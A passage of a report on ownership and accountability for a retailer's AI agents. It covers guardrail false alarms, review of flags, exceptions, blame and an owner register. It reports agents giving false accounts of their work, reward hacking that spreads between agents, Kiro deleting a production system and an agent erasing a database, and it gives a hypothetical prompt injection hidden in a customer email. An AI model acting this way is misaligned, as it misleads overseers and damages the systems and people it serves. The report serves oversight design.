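| The retailer's (assumed) | All agents' calls | 0.5% | 10% |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | Employees' calls | 0.4% | 17% |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| Guardrail with a report of effects, Wu and colleagues | Tasks with hidden harm | 1.0% | 7.8% (tasks that ended in harm) |
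| Qwen3.5-27B, Jing and colleagues | Access requests with full permissions | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Wu and colleagues counted whole tasks and the others counted single actions or requests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. None of these tests covered a retailer's agents. They suggest that a rate of 0.5% is achievable, but that the retailer's rate could be forty times that if its requests are often ambiguous.

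### What the reviewer can find

If the retailer records only "violation" or "false positive", it can't tell what needs repair. *PinSieve* (2026), a paper on a system that checks the quality of online content, describes a review module that sorts the system's misses by cause, such as a badly set score, a model that misread the content, or an ambiguous policy. Each cause calls for a different repair. The retailer can sort its flags in the same way, using five findings.

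| Finding | How it might explain the 450-euro refund | Verdict | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent erred | The machine cost 45 euros and the agent misplaced the decimal point | Violation | Roth corrects the agent |
| The rule is too broad | A supervisor had approved the refund where the guardrail couldn't see it | False positive | The guardrail's owner, with Roth's help |
| The permission was too wide | The order came from a business customer, and Vogel never meant the agent to handle those | Violation, if a rule limits the agent to its registered purpose | Vogel decides what the agent needs, and Roth narrows its credential |
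| Outside text manipulated the agent | The customer's email contained hidden instructions to refund ten times the price | Violation | The security officer investigates, and Roth limits what an email can make the agent do |
| The evidence is insufficient | The agent's record of the task is missing | Undecided | Whoever runs the system that should have kept the record |

More than one finding can apply. If refund-eu refunds a stranger's order because of instructions in an email, outside text manipulated the agent and its permission was too wide. The reviewer should record both, because even if that email is blocked, the same permission could be misused through another one.

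"The agent erred" also covers more than one kind of fault. Anthropic distinguishes an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy, from overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of. If refund-eu misread the price, Roth might add a check against the order. If it raised the refund to please an angry customer, he should limit its freedom to set the amount.

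The retailer should not count undecided flags as false alarms, because an owner could then improve an agent's record by keeping poor logs. It should also separate out cases where the guardrail itself failed. Jing and colleagues asked one small model to give its decisions with reasons in a set format, and it returned nothing usable for 117 to 124 of 160 requests. Each failure blocked the request, so a simple count of blocked actions would have counted these failures as successes. The retailer should send such cases to the guardrail's owner as faults, and Roth shouldn't have to explain them.

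Reviewers will agree more often if the retailer asks whether the agent broke a particular rule than if it asks whether the action was risky, because a question like "Did the agent try to refund more than 200 euros without approval?" depends less on the reviewer's temperament. Jing and colleagues gave three security experts the policy, the request and the evidence, and all three reached the same verdict in 186 of 200 cases. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Turan's three reviewers, who judged how risky 125 actions were, reached only 0.52. The gap partly reflects the study design, since Turan deliberately chose hard cases and the reviewers were AI models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict.

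Reviewers also need logs that the agent doesn't write, because an agent's account of its work may be false. OpenAI reported such a case in October 2026, according to Reuters, in which an agent gave its user a false account of its work. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI's agents. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models on office tasks and counted 290 runs in which a model broke a rule and also made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the system had refused. The paper recommends recording every tool result outside the model and checking the system after the agent reports a change.

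Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't influence its decision with them. A human reviewer can do nearly the same by forming a first view from the payment system's log before reading what refund-eu wrote. The agent's explanation may help Roth find the cause, but it is weak evidence that the refund was correct.

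### How Google handles false alarms from its code checks

Google has managed a similar problem for years with Tricorder, a system that automatically checks programmers' code and posts the results as comments when they send a change for review. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reported that the system produced about 93,000 results a day. Programmers across the company had written the checks, and a core team of two or three people maintained the system.

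Google's earlier attempts used a tool called FindBugs, which ran nightly. In 2006 the company began showing the results on a dashboard, but few programmers used it. A small central team then began examining new warnings and filing reports on the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers across the company reviewed 3,954 of these warnings but fixed only 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). Many of the errors were real but not important enough to fix. Programmers at Facebook likewise ignored the nightly Infer reports almost entirely, so at both companies finding errors was not enough to get them fixed.

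Google therefore judges Tricorder's checks by what programmers do with their reports. An "effective false positive" is any report that a programmer chooses not to act on, even if it is correct. A wrong report that leads the programmer to make the code clearer doesn't count. Each report has a "Not useful" button, which also offers to file a complaint with the check's author. Reviewers can press "Please fix", and programmers can press "Apply fix" to accept a suggested correction. A check's not-useful rate is its "Not useful" clicks divided by the total clicks on all three buttons.

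At 10%, the check goes on probation and its author must show progress in fixing it. Above 25%, Google may switch it off immediately, though it usually works with the author first. Google can also remove a check if nobody deals with complaints about it. Sadowski and colleagues write that the threat of removal and pride in their work make check authors highly motivated to fix problems.

One check for errors in code comments began on probation. Its author got the rate below 10%, but a new fault made it jump in the 24th week of 2014. The author used the complaints and click logs to trace the fault, and released a fix in week 33. Another check was much simpler to fix. 75% of its complaints came from people misreading its message, and rewording the message or linking to an explanation resolved those complaints.

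In a later account, Google puts the effective false-positive rate across all checks at just under 5%. Clicks are a rough measure because many people ignore a useless comment without clicking anything. Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", according to the 2018 article, but it turned out to suit programmers and matches the limit for similar systems elsewhere.

### Guardrails need owners too

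The retailer can't adopt the 10% limit for code checks unchanged, because it would have to switch off almost every guardrail it has. With 18 true flags a day, the limit would allow only two false ones, so the guardrails could wrongly flag only one harmless call in 100,000. Auto mode's published rate is 400 times that. The limit works for code checks because errors in new code are common, whereas violations by agents are rare and sometimes do serious damage.

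The retailer also can't let the person who receives a flag decide whether it marks a violation. Google counts a warning as a failure if programmers keep ignoring it, even if the warning is correct. But if Roth ignores a correct warning that refund-eu is sending customers' addresses to a stranger, sending them is still a violation. The retailer should therefore record whether the action was a violation separately from Roth's opinion of the flag. A "not useful" button can collect that opinion without closing the case.

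The duty to repair a check is still worth copying. No one has tested it on agents' guardrails, but without it, nobody would have to act on a finding that a rule is too broad. Every guardrail should have an owner, a person or team that maintains its rule and is responsible for its false positives. At the retailer, Samira Haddad in payment controls owns the guardrail on refunds. Vogel chose the 200-euro limit for her agent, but Haddad maintains the check that enforces such limits for every agent that pays customers.

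When a reviewer finds that the rule is too broad, Haddad receives the case with its evidence. If several agents raise the same false alarm, she can repair the guardrail once, for instance by letting it read supervisors' approvals. Otherwise, forty separate owners would each have to work around it. She should start with the wording of the notice, since that was the problem in so many of the complaints at Google. The retailer can set a deadline for her answer, perhaps ten working days.

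Haddad's limit on false alarms should depend on the harm the rule prevents. For small refunds, the retailer might put the guardrail on probation if more than half its flags are false. For leaks of personal data, it might accept 99 false alarms for every real one. If Haddad doesn't reduce the false alarms from a small-refund rule, the retailer can change the guardrail from blocking to reporting, which stops the disruption but keeps the record. It shouldn't judge her on false alarms alone, because the easiest way to eliminate them is to weaken the rule until it catches nothing.

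### When owners judge their own agents

Roth usually knows better than anyone what refund-eu was supposed to do, but he also has the most to gain from calling a flag false. A violation means extra work for him, and perhaps an awkward conversation with Vogel, who may have promised her own manager faster refunds. This can affect his judgment even if he's honest. He'll also expect the next flag to be false after a hundred false alarms from the same rule.

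Some companies accept this risk. OpenAI, for example, lets users resume sessions that its monitor has paused. This is quick, and it's reasonable when the user mostly risks their own work. But a mistaken verdict on refund-eu harms the retailer and its customers, who have no say in the decision.

GitHub has a better rule for its Copilot coding agent, which proposes changes to a project as pull requests. Some projects require a certain number of approvals before they accept a pull request. The person who asked Copilot for the change may approve it, but their approval doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it too. The requester can still contribute what they know, but can't decide alone. Google applies the same principle to people. Sadowski and colleagues note in the 2018 article that even the owner of a piece of code needs another person's review before changing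 it.

At the retailer, Roth's "false positive" could likewise count as a recommendation. For a serious flag, a second reviewer who neither owns the agent nor requested the task should confirm that recommendation before the case closes. GitHub's rule excludes only the requester, so two colleagues could approve each other's requests. To prevent this, the retailer should choose the second reviewer itself, ideally from outside Vogel's team. The reviewer shouldn't be Haddad if the dispute is about her rule, since she also has an interest in the answer.

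The second reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing Roth's, as the experts did in Jing and colleagues' study. Those experts disagreed on only 14 cases, and discussing them changed the majority's verdict in three. A disagreement at the retailer would be a good reason to discuss the case too, and may show that the rule is unclear.

Reviewing every flag twice would double the work, so the retailer should save second reviews for cases where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. If 20 of the 118 daily flags left after the exceptions are serious, reviewing those 20 again takes 80 minutes a day.

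An automated second reviewer is cheaper but may do more harm than good if it can veto actions. When Jing and colleagues added a second model, gpt-oss-safeguard, after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to approve, the pair made one fewer wrong approval but refused 171 more permitted requests. The retailer could instead use such a model only to pick out verdicts for a person to recheck.

For the remaining flags, the retailer can re-review a random sample. Having someone outside the team check ten closed flags a day takes 40 minutes. The sample will miss most individual mistakes, but it can reveal that an owner makes them repeatedly. If an owner wrongly dismisses one flag in twenty, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such mistake, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. An owner who knows that anyone may reopen a closed case also has a reason to write down why it was a false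 alarm.

The retailer can also use sampling to learn its real error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail system for agents, warns that the share of actions a guardrail blocks cannot be used to determine its false positive rate. To estimate that rate, an organisation needs examples with known answers or a sample that someone has judged independently. If owners alone decide which flags are false, the retailer's estimate will partly reflect their optimism.

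Re-reviewing flags can't reveal violations that raised no flag. A random sample of unflagged calls is also unlikely to reveal them. With two missed violations among almost 199,000 unflagged calls, a sample of 100 has about a one in 1,000 chance of including one. Testing the guardrail on pairs of cases, as Jing and colleagues do, is more practical. A pair could be the same refund requested once with a valid approval and once after the approval has lapsed. If the guardrail gives the same answer both times, it isn't checking whether the approval is still valid.

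### Narrow exceptions with an end date

Exceptions reduce false alarms more than any other measure, but they also hide the most violations. People who write their own exceptions tend to make them very broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can write a program to do almost anything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and keeps only narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that formats code.

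The equivalent at the retailer would be "refund-eu may exceed 200 euros", which would end the false alarms by ending the check. Suppose the manufacturer recalls a coffee machine, and finance approves a full refund for everyone who bought it. The guardrail doesn't know this and flags each one. A suitable exception might look like this:

```
Exception 112
Agent:        refund-eu
Rule:         refunds over 200 EUR need a supervisor's approval
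Permits:      refunds for coffee machine KM-4, up to the price
              paid, once per order
Reason:       finance approved all recall refunds
Asked for by: D. Roth
Approved by:  S. Haddad
Starts:       1 December
Ends:         31 December
```

Roth asks for the exception and Haddad approves it, so neither can suppress the flags alone. If refund-eu misreads 45 euros as 450, the guardrail still flags the refund because it exceeds the price paid. The exception expires after 31 December, so the flags return and someone has to decide whether the reason for it still applies. If the reason is permanent, Haddad should change the rule instead of renewing the exception every month.

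Before approving the exception, Haddad can run it against last month's reviewed flags and list those it would have removed. If any were confirmed violations, the exception is too broad. She should look at individual cases, because gains can offset losses in a total. When Jing and colleagues changed the format in which models gave their decisions, in five of six runs some permitted requests newly went through, while others that had previously gone through no longer did. This test covers only violations that the guardrail caught and a reviewer recognised.

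Some rules should allow no exceptions. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending a company's code or secrets outside the company, even when the user asks. The retailer might treat changes to the logs and exports of customer data the same way.

Exceptions must also be visible to the guardrail's owner. Google once let programmers hide the results of particular checks from their own view. When it removed the setting, many people complained, and the Tricorder team asked what annoyed them. The team learned that a check for C++ had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C, where its results were useless. The team hadn't known because the people affected had hidden the results. If Roth and six other owners ask Haddad for the same exception, her rule probably has a fault.

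## What owners should and should not be held responsible for

The reviewer finds that refund-eu misread 45 euros as 450, so the flag marks a violation. Roth now has to correct the agent. Whether he should also lose part of his bonus is a separate question, and a company that tells its staff only that owners are "responsible" can easily answer it without meaning to.

Responsibility for an agent may involve four duties. The first is to respond, by accepting the flag and making sure the agent has stopped. The second is to explain what the agent was meant to do, what changed and what the owner knew. The third is to repair the agent and help put right the damage. The fourth is to accept a penalty, such as a formal warning, a poor appraisal or a smaller bonus.

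An agent's owner should be responsible for responding, explaining and repairing, even if they were not at fault. Suppose Roth took over the agent refund-eu yesterday, and the error is six months old. He is still the right person to call, because he has the access and someone must act. He can explain how the agent works, even if he can't yet explain the error. But it would be unfair to cut his bonus for his predecessor's mistake. An owner should be penalized only if they were at fault, meaning that they did or neglected something within their control that a careful person in the same position would have handled differently.

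Ownership affects penalties indirectly, because it creates tasks that the owner can neglect. If Roth accepts the flag and ignores it for three days, the retailer can fairly penalise him for the delay, even if the misread price came from a model update he knew nothing about.

### Repair without blame on Wikipedia

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have run bots, programs that edit pages automatically, for more than twenty years. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, each bot has its own account, and the account's page must prominently identify the operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot does when it malfunctions, even if the operator was careful. To run a bot, operators must also answer questions promptly and politely, or find someone who will. When a bot edits at another user's request, the edit must also include that user's name, as the retailer's log includes Brandt's.

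The policy treats malfunctions as normal, and anyone with a complaint should assume good faith. If a bot does serious harm, people can press the stop button that many operators provide, or ask an administrator to block the bot's account. Either step stops the damage without implying that the operator did anything wrong. Operators risk sanctions mainly for their own choices, such as running a bot without approval or on tasks its approval doesn't cover. Bots with administrators' powers can do far more damage, and neglecting one counts as misuse.

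The volunteers who approve bots on Wikipedia can withdraw a bot's approval but have no authority over its operator. Complaints about a person go through Wikipedia's general dispute process. The retailer could do the same by letting the reviewer of a flag decide what happens to refund-eu but not to Roth. Roth could then admit a mistake to the reviewer at less risk.

Mistakes are easier to repair on Wikipedia than at the retailer. Bots normally make at most twenty edits a minute, so a fault that runs for an hour could leave 1,200 bad edits, but Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page and the operator can restore them. Roth can't take back a bank transfer. He also was picked by the retailer, while Wikipedia's operators volunteer. And he has less control over the agent, because refund-eu runs on another company's model. His duty to repair should therefore be limited to fixing what he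 can change in the agent and tracking down the wrong payments. The retailer should cover the payments.

### The case for strict responsibility

A company could go further and penalise the owner for every violation, whoever caused it. This gives the owner a strong reason to prevent violations by testing more, asking for narrower permissions or refusing to launch. The rule is quick to apply because nobody has to establish fault first. It also ensures that someone is held responsible when a developer, a product manager, a model supplier and a guardrail's owner have all contributed to an error and each can truthfully point to the others. Finally, it removes an owner's incentive to leave the logs unread, which under a rule based on fault would let her honestly say she had no idea.

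US aviation regulations have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this rule, according to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). But the same regulation also gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft, and few owners have comparable authority over their agents.

Most of these advantages don't depend on penalties. If the duties to respond and repair apply regardless of fault, Roth will stop refund-eu without waiting for a decision about who was at fault, and nobody can leave the repair to someone else. The retailer can also deal with the unread logs more simply, by making reading them part of the owner's job, so that an owner who doesn't read them is at fault.

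Only the argument about incentives requires penalties, and it holds only to the extent that the owner can influence the outcome. If Roth is penalized for the effects of a model update that he could neither foresee nor refuse, being more careful won't help him. The penalty instead gives him a reason to avoid owning agents or to report fewer violations.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

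Elish argues that control of an aircraft is now divided between pilots, software and designers, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She calls the result a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even though that person had only limited control over it.

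The people in her examples did make mistakes. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, so the operators relied on a different reading that misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the pilots had reacted wrongly after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Airbus already knew about the problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

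In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how often people blame the wrong person. Her counterexample, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25, may be more useful to a company. In the mid-1980s, it gave several patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed the software and its manufacturer, not the technicians. She suggests this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already spent months on the causes. People seem most likely to blame the person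 nearest to an accident when they assign blame quickly.

An agent register makes quick blame easier because people can use it to identify an owner in seconds, before anyone knows the cause. The retailer should contact the owner immediately for help, but wait for the findings before using the owner's name for anything else.

### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had interrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to a summary in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers let Amazon's own agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level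 permissions and that nobody had to review their changes. A senior employee called two outages "small but entirely foreseeable", in remarks reprinted by The Stack.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

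These accounts of the December event are compatible. Kiro may well have chosen to delete the system, and an engineer's role allowed it to. Strict responsibility would put all the blame on that engineer. Some blame might be fair, if the engineer could see what Kiro was about to do and let it continue. But "user error" is an odd way to describe a role with more access than anyone expected. Amazon's explanation leaves out whoever configured that role and whoever allowed changes to go ahead without the second person's approval that Techzine describes as normal. This comes close to making the engineer a moral crumple zone, though a mild one, since Amazon didn't name the engineer and none of these reports mentions a penalty.

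Amazon's changes after the incident are better evidence of the cause than its own label for it. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use) and trained its staff. Peer review would help whichever engineer was at the keyboard, so Amazon evidently saw a problem with its process as well as with the user. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague's quick glance is enough, the rule will do little to prevent the next failure and will only add a second person to blame.

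It is hard to tell how well these changes worked. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. They didn't involve AWS, so they aren't evidence that December's safeguards failed. Amazon said that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The company again cited user error, but conceded that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The engineer didn't control how far the error could spread, and may not have controlled the wiki either.

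The Decoder reported that Amazon then began requiring a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change by junior and mid-level engineers, which Amazon denies. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing the code. If senior engineers approved changes without reading them, such a rule would mainly provide someone to blame.

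In Nolan's main example, the blame did fit. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on his new laptop caused the deletion. He had let the agent plan and carry out the changes without asking him, and he later wrote that he had relied on it too much. Grigorev set the permissions, gave the instructions and owned the data, so he had the control that the AWS engineer may have lacked. He also restored the database, with help from AWS.

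### Causes that no single owner controls

Roth controls refund-eu's instructions and permissions, but much of its behaviour comes from the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of reward hacking, which means passing a check without properly doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

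Suppose the retailer's agents carry out 40,000 tasks a day, and one in a hundred offers a chance to cheat. At the rates Gray Swan measured, the agents would cheat about 3 times a day with the best of these models and about 250 times with the worst. Roth could work carefully in both cases and still have very different records.

The exact rates won't carry over to refunds. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and Grok 78% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Both tests show that the choice of model matters a great deal. If the retailer requires one model for all 400 agents, whoever chose it should explain the choice and replace the model if it does badly. Roth still has to report problems and use the remedies he has. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that plain instructions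 such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. If Roth may choose any model and picks one with a poor record for an agent that pays out money, he should have to justify that choice.

Other agents can also lead an agent to violate a guardrail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

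Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Warnings worked better in the networks, where 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after cheating first spread, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

All the tasks were programming problems, the networks used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheater. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time. But Import AI (2026) describes a similar case from Google DeepMind, in which 100 agents worked on 71 math problems. After one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, the trick spread through a shared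 library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Suppose another team's agent is supposed to inspect returned goods but learns to write "inspected" without looking at the photographs. Refund-eu reads its notes and starts approving refunds the same way. Roth must still stop and repair refund-eu, because nobody else can do it as fast. The other agent's owners must repair it and warn everyone whose agents read its notes. Whoever runs the shared notes should remove the bad entries, since agents may copy them even with a "rejected" label. None of them should wait for agreement on who started it.

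Roth may still be partly responsible even though the cheating began elsewhere. Vaid found that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. If Roth wrote a similar sentence for refund-eu, he should correct it. Penalising him would make sense only if he had reason to know its effect, for instance because the retailer had warned its developers about such wording.

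### What accountability does to people's judgement

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear, and if they believe the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their view. When people have already committed themselves, accountability tends to make them defend what they did. If they know the audience's opinion, they often adopt it.

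This means that before Roth changes refund-eu's configuration, the retailer should tell him what he will have to justify, rather than waiting for a flag. Whoever asks him about a flag shouldn't start by suggesting that he was careless, because he would probably spend the conversation defending himself.

Several experiments compared holding people accountable for their decision process with holding them accountable for the outcome. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw studied people who had backed a product that then did badly. They put less additional money into it if they expected others to judge how they decided rather than how things turned out. A manager in Vogel's position who is judged on outcomes might likewise keep using a failing agent, hoping that a good month will vindicate her.

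Later evidence gives more support to judging people by outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their method, though the method group shared knowledge more effectively. Combining the two kinds preserved much of each benefit.

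Unlike forecasters in a tournament, however, the retailer's owners don't get a stream of clear results. With 20 violations a day across 400 agents, an average agent commits 1.5 a month. Even if every agent were equally well run, chance alone would give about 22% of owners no violations in a given month and about 19% three or more. A bonus tied to that number would mostly reward luck. Counting flags would be even worse, because most are false alarms. The retailer can use outcomes to decide which agents to examine, but judge their owners on whether they tested changes, answered flags and kept permissions narrow. None of these studies involved people who own AI agents, so this is an inference from other kinds of work.

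### Blameless reviews and negligence

Many software companies try to avoid defensiveness by holding blameless reviews after an incident. The people involved write down what happened, what they knew at each point and what should change. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) advises reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then at Etsy, argued that engineers who fear punishment leave out the details that others need to prevent a repeat.

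Critics object that blameless reviews excuse negligence. If every error has a cause in the system, they argue, nobody has to answer for turning off the logs to save time. Allspaw answers that engineers remain accountable because they must give a full account and help prevent a recurrence. In this report's terms, a blameless review keeps the duties to respond, explain and repair, and drops only the penalty. This answers most of the objection, but it doesn't deal with someone who acts recklessly and then explains it well.

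James Reason's *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) describes the substitution test, in which a reviewer asks whether another competent person with the same information, training and workload might well have done the same. If so, punishing the person achieves little, because the next one will make the same mistake. If Roth skipped a test that every developer at the retailer skips, the retailer should fix the testing, but he should have to explain himself if he turned off a test that everyone else runs.

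The retailer can hold the blameless review first and have different people handle discipline separately. It should list in advance the few acts that lead to a disciplinary inquiry, such as deleting evidence, disabling a log, getting around a guardrail or repeatedly ignoring flags. That inquiry can use the logs, but it shouldn't use what Roth volunteered in the review, because he and his colleagues would then volunteer less next time.

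A review can also be too lenient towards the company. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, writes that an Amazon document prepared for the March meeting listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon disputes the role of AI in those incidents. Whatever the reason for the deletion, reviewers who leave out management's decisions will tend to attribute incidents to the people who carried out those decisions.

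### Internal ownership and legal liability

Naming Vogel as the business owner doesn't make her liable to the retailer's customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told him, which a British Columbia tribunal summarised as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision didn't depend on which employee looked after the chatbot. It doesn't bind other courts, but a customer misled by refund-eu would likewise bring a claim against the retailer, not Vogel.

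Employment law determines whether the retailer can recover such losses from an employee, and it often protects people who make ordinary mistakes. German labour courts, for example, generally make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness, a share for ordinary negligence, and up to the full loss for gross negligence or intent. An internal policy that charged owners for every wrong refund might therefore be unenforceable as well as unwise.

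Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. The obligation rests on the organisation, which would breach it by choosing an overseer who has no power to intervene. An agent that pays refunds probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that used the same logs to rate Brandt's performance at work probably would be.

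### A rule for the refund agent

The retailer could require everyone listed for refund-eu to respond, explain and repair within the limits of what they can change, whether or not they are at fault. Under this rule, it could penalise someone only for a choice that was theirs to make, on a task they knew they had, and only if a careful colleague in the same position would have acted differently.

| | Respond | Explain | Repair | Penalty only if, for example |
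|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth, technical owner | Accept flags and confirm that the agent has stopped | What the agent did and what changed | Code, configuration and credentials | He skipped a required test or ignored flags |
| Vogel, business owner | Decide whether refunds may continue | Why the agent has this job and this limit | Narrow the job and arrange corrections for customers | She kept the agent running after Roth warned her |
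| Brandt, requester | Answer questions about his instruction | What he meant | Withdraw or reword the instruction | He split a refund to get around the limit |
| Haddad, guardrail owner | Answer complaints about the rule | Why the guardrail missed or misjudged the action | The rule and its wording | She left a known fault past the deadline |
| Whoever prescribed the model | Tell owners about known problems | Why the retailer uses this model | Replace or restrict the model | They ignored evidence that it was unsafe for payments |

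Under this rule, Roth's responsibility for the misplaced decimal point depends on its cause. He changed the configuration at 13:40 and the flags followed, so he has to stop the affected tasks, explain the change and correct it. If he ran the required tests and they passed, he faces no penalty, and the retailer should add a test for prices. If he skipped them out of impatience, a warning is fair. If the supplier changed the model at lunchtime and the timing of his own change was a coincidence, he still has to make the repair, but he has nothing to apologise for. If he asked for a day to test the change and Vogel told him to release it at once, any penalty should be hers.

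## Keeping ownership current and testing that it works

Vogel and Roth can answer for refund-eu only as long as the register names the right people. Suppose that every year a tenth of the retailer's owners leave and another tenth change jobs. With two owners for each of 400 agents, about 160 of the 800 names go out of date in the first year, or about three a week. If nobody corrects them, about 52 agents have no correct name after two years, assuming each owner leaves or changes jobs independently of the other.

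### What the register should contain

Besides the owners' names, an entry should show what they have agreed to answer for. The one for refund-eu might look like this:

```
Agent:            refund-eu, permanent number 2291
Status:           active, last call today
Purpose:          pay refunds to customers in the EU
Owner number:     0417
Business owner:   Ines Vogel, accepted 2 March, confirmed 5 October
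Technical owner:  Daniel Roth, accepted 2 March, confirmed 6 October
Deputies:         Lena Hoffmann (technical), returns team (business)
Earlier owners:   P. Lang, 14 January to 2 March
Created:          14 January by P. Lang, from template "refunds"
Model:            supplier's version of 18 November
Tools:            orders, email, payout
Credentials:      certificate refund-eu, one token per task
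Permissions:      refunds up to 200 EUR without approval
Exceptions:       112, ends 31 December
Next review:      5 January
```

The permanent number matters because people reuse names. If the retailer retires refund-eu and a new agent takes the name, an old log entry could lead to the wrong owners.

Companies that use Entra get many of these fields automatically. According to Microsoft, administrators can see an agent's name, description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs. The retailer would still have to add the model and the dates on which the owners accepted. Rencore, a software vendor, also records which application created each agent. It counts how many of the agent's owners have deactivated accounts, and any count above zero is an early sign of trouble.

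Owners will forget to update the register, so the retailer should tie each update to a system that already knows about the change.

| Event | What changes in the register | What triggers the update |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates an agent | A new entry, which both owners accept | The login server refuses a credential without one |
| Its model, tools or permissions change | The new details, and a fresh acceptance if the agent can now do more harm | The release system, or a notice from the model's supplier |
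| An owner changes jobs or leaves | The successor's name, with dates for both people | The personnel system, as soon as it records the coming change |
| The agent falls idle | Its status, and the owners' decision to keep or retire it | 60 days without a call |
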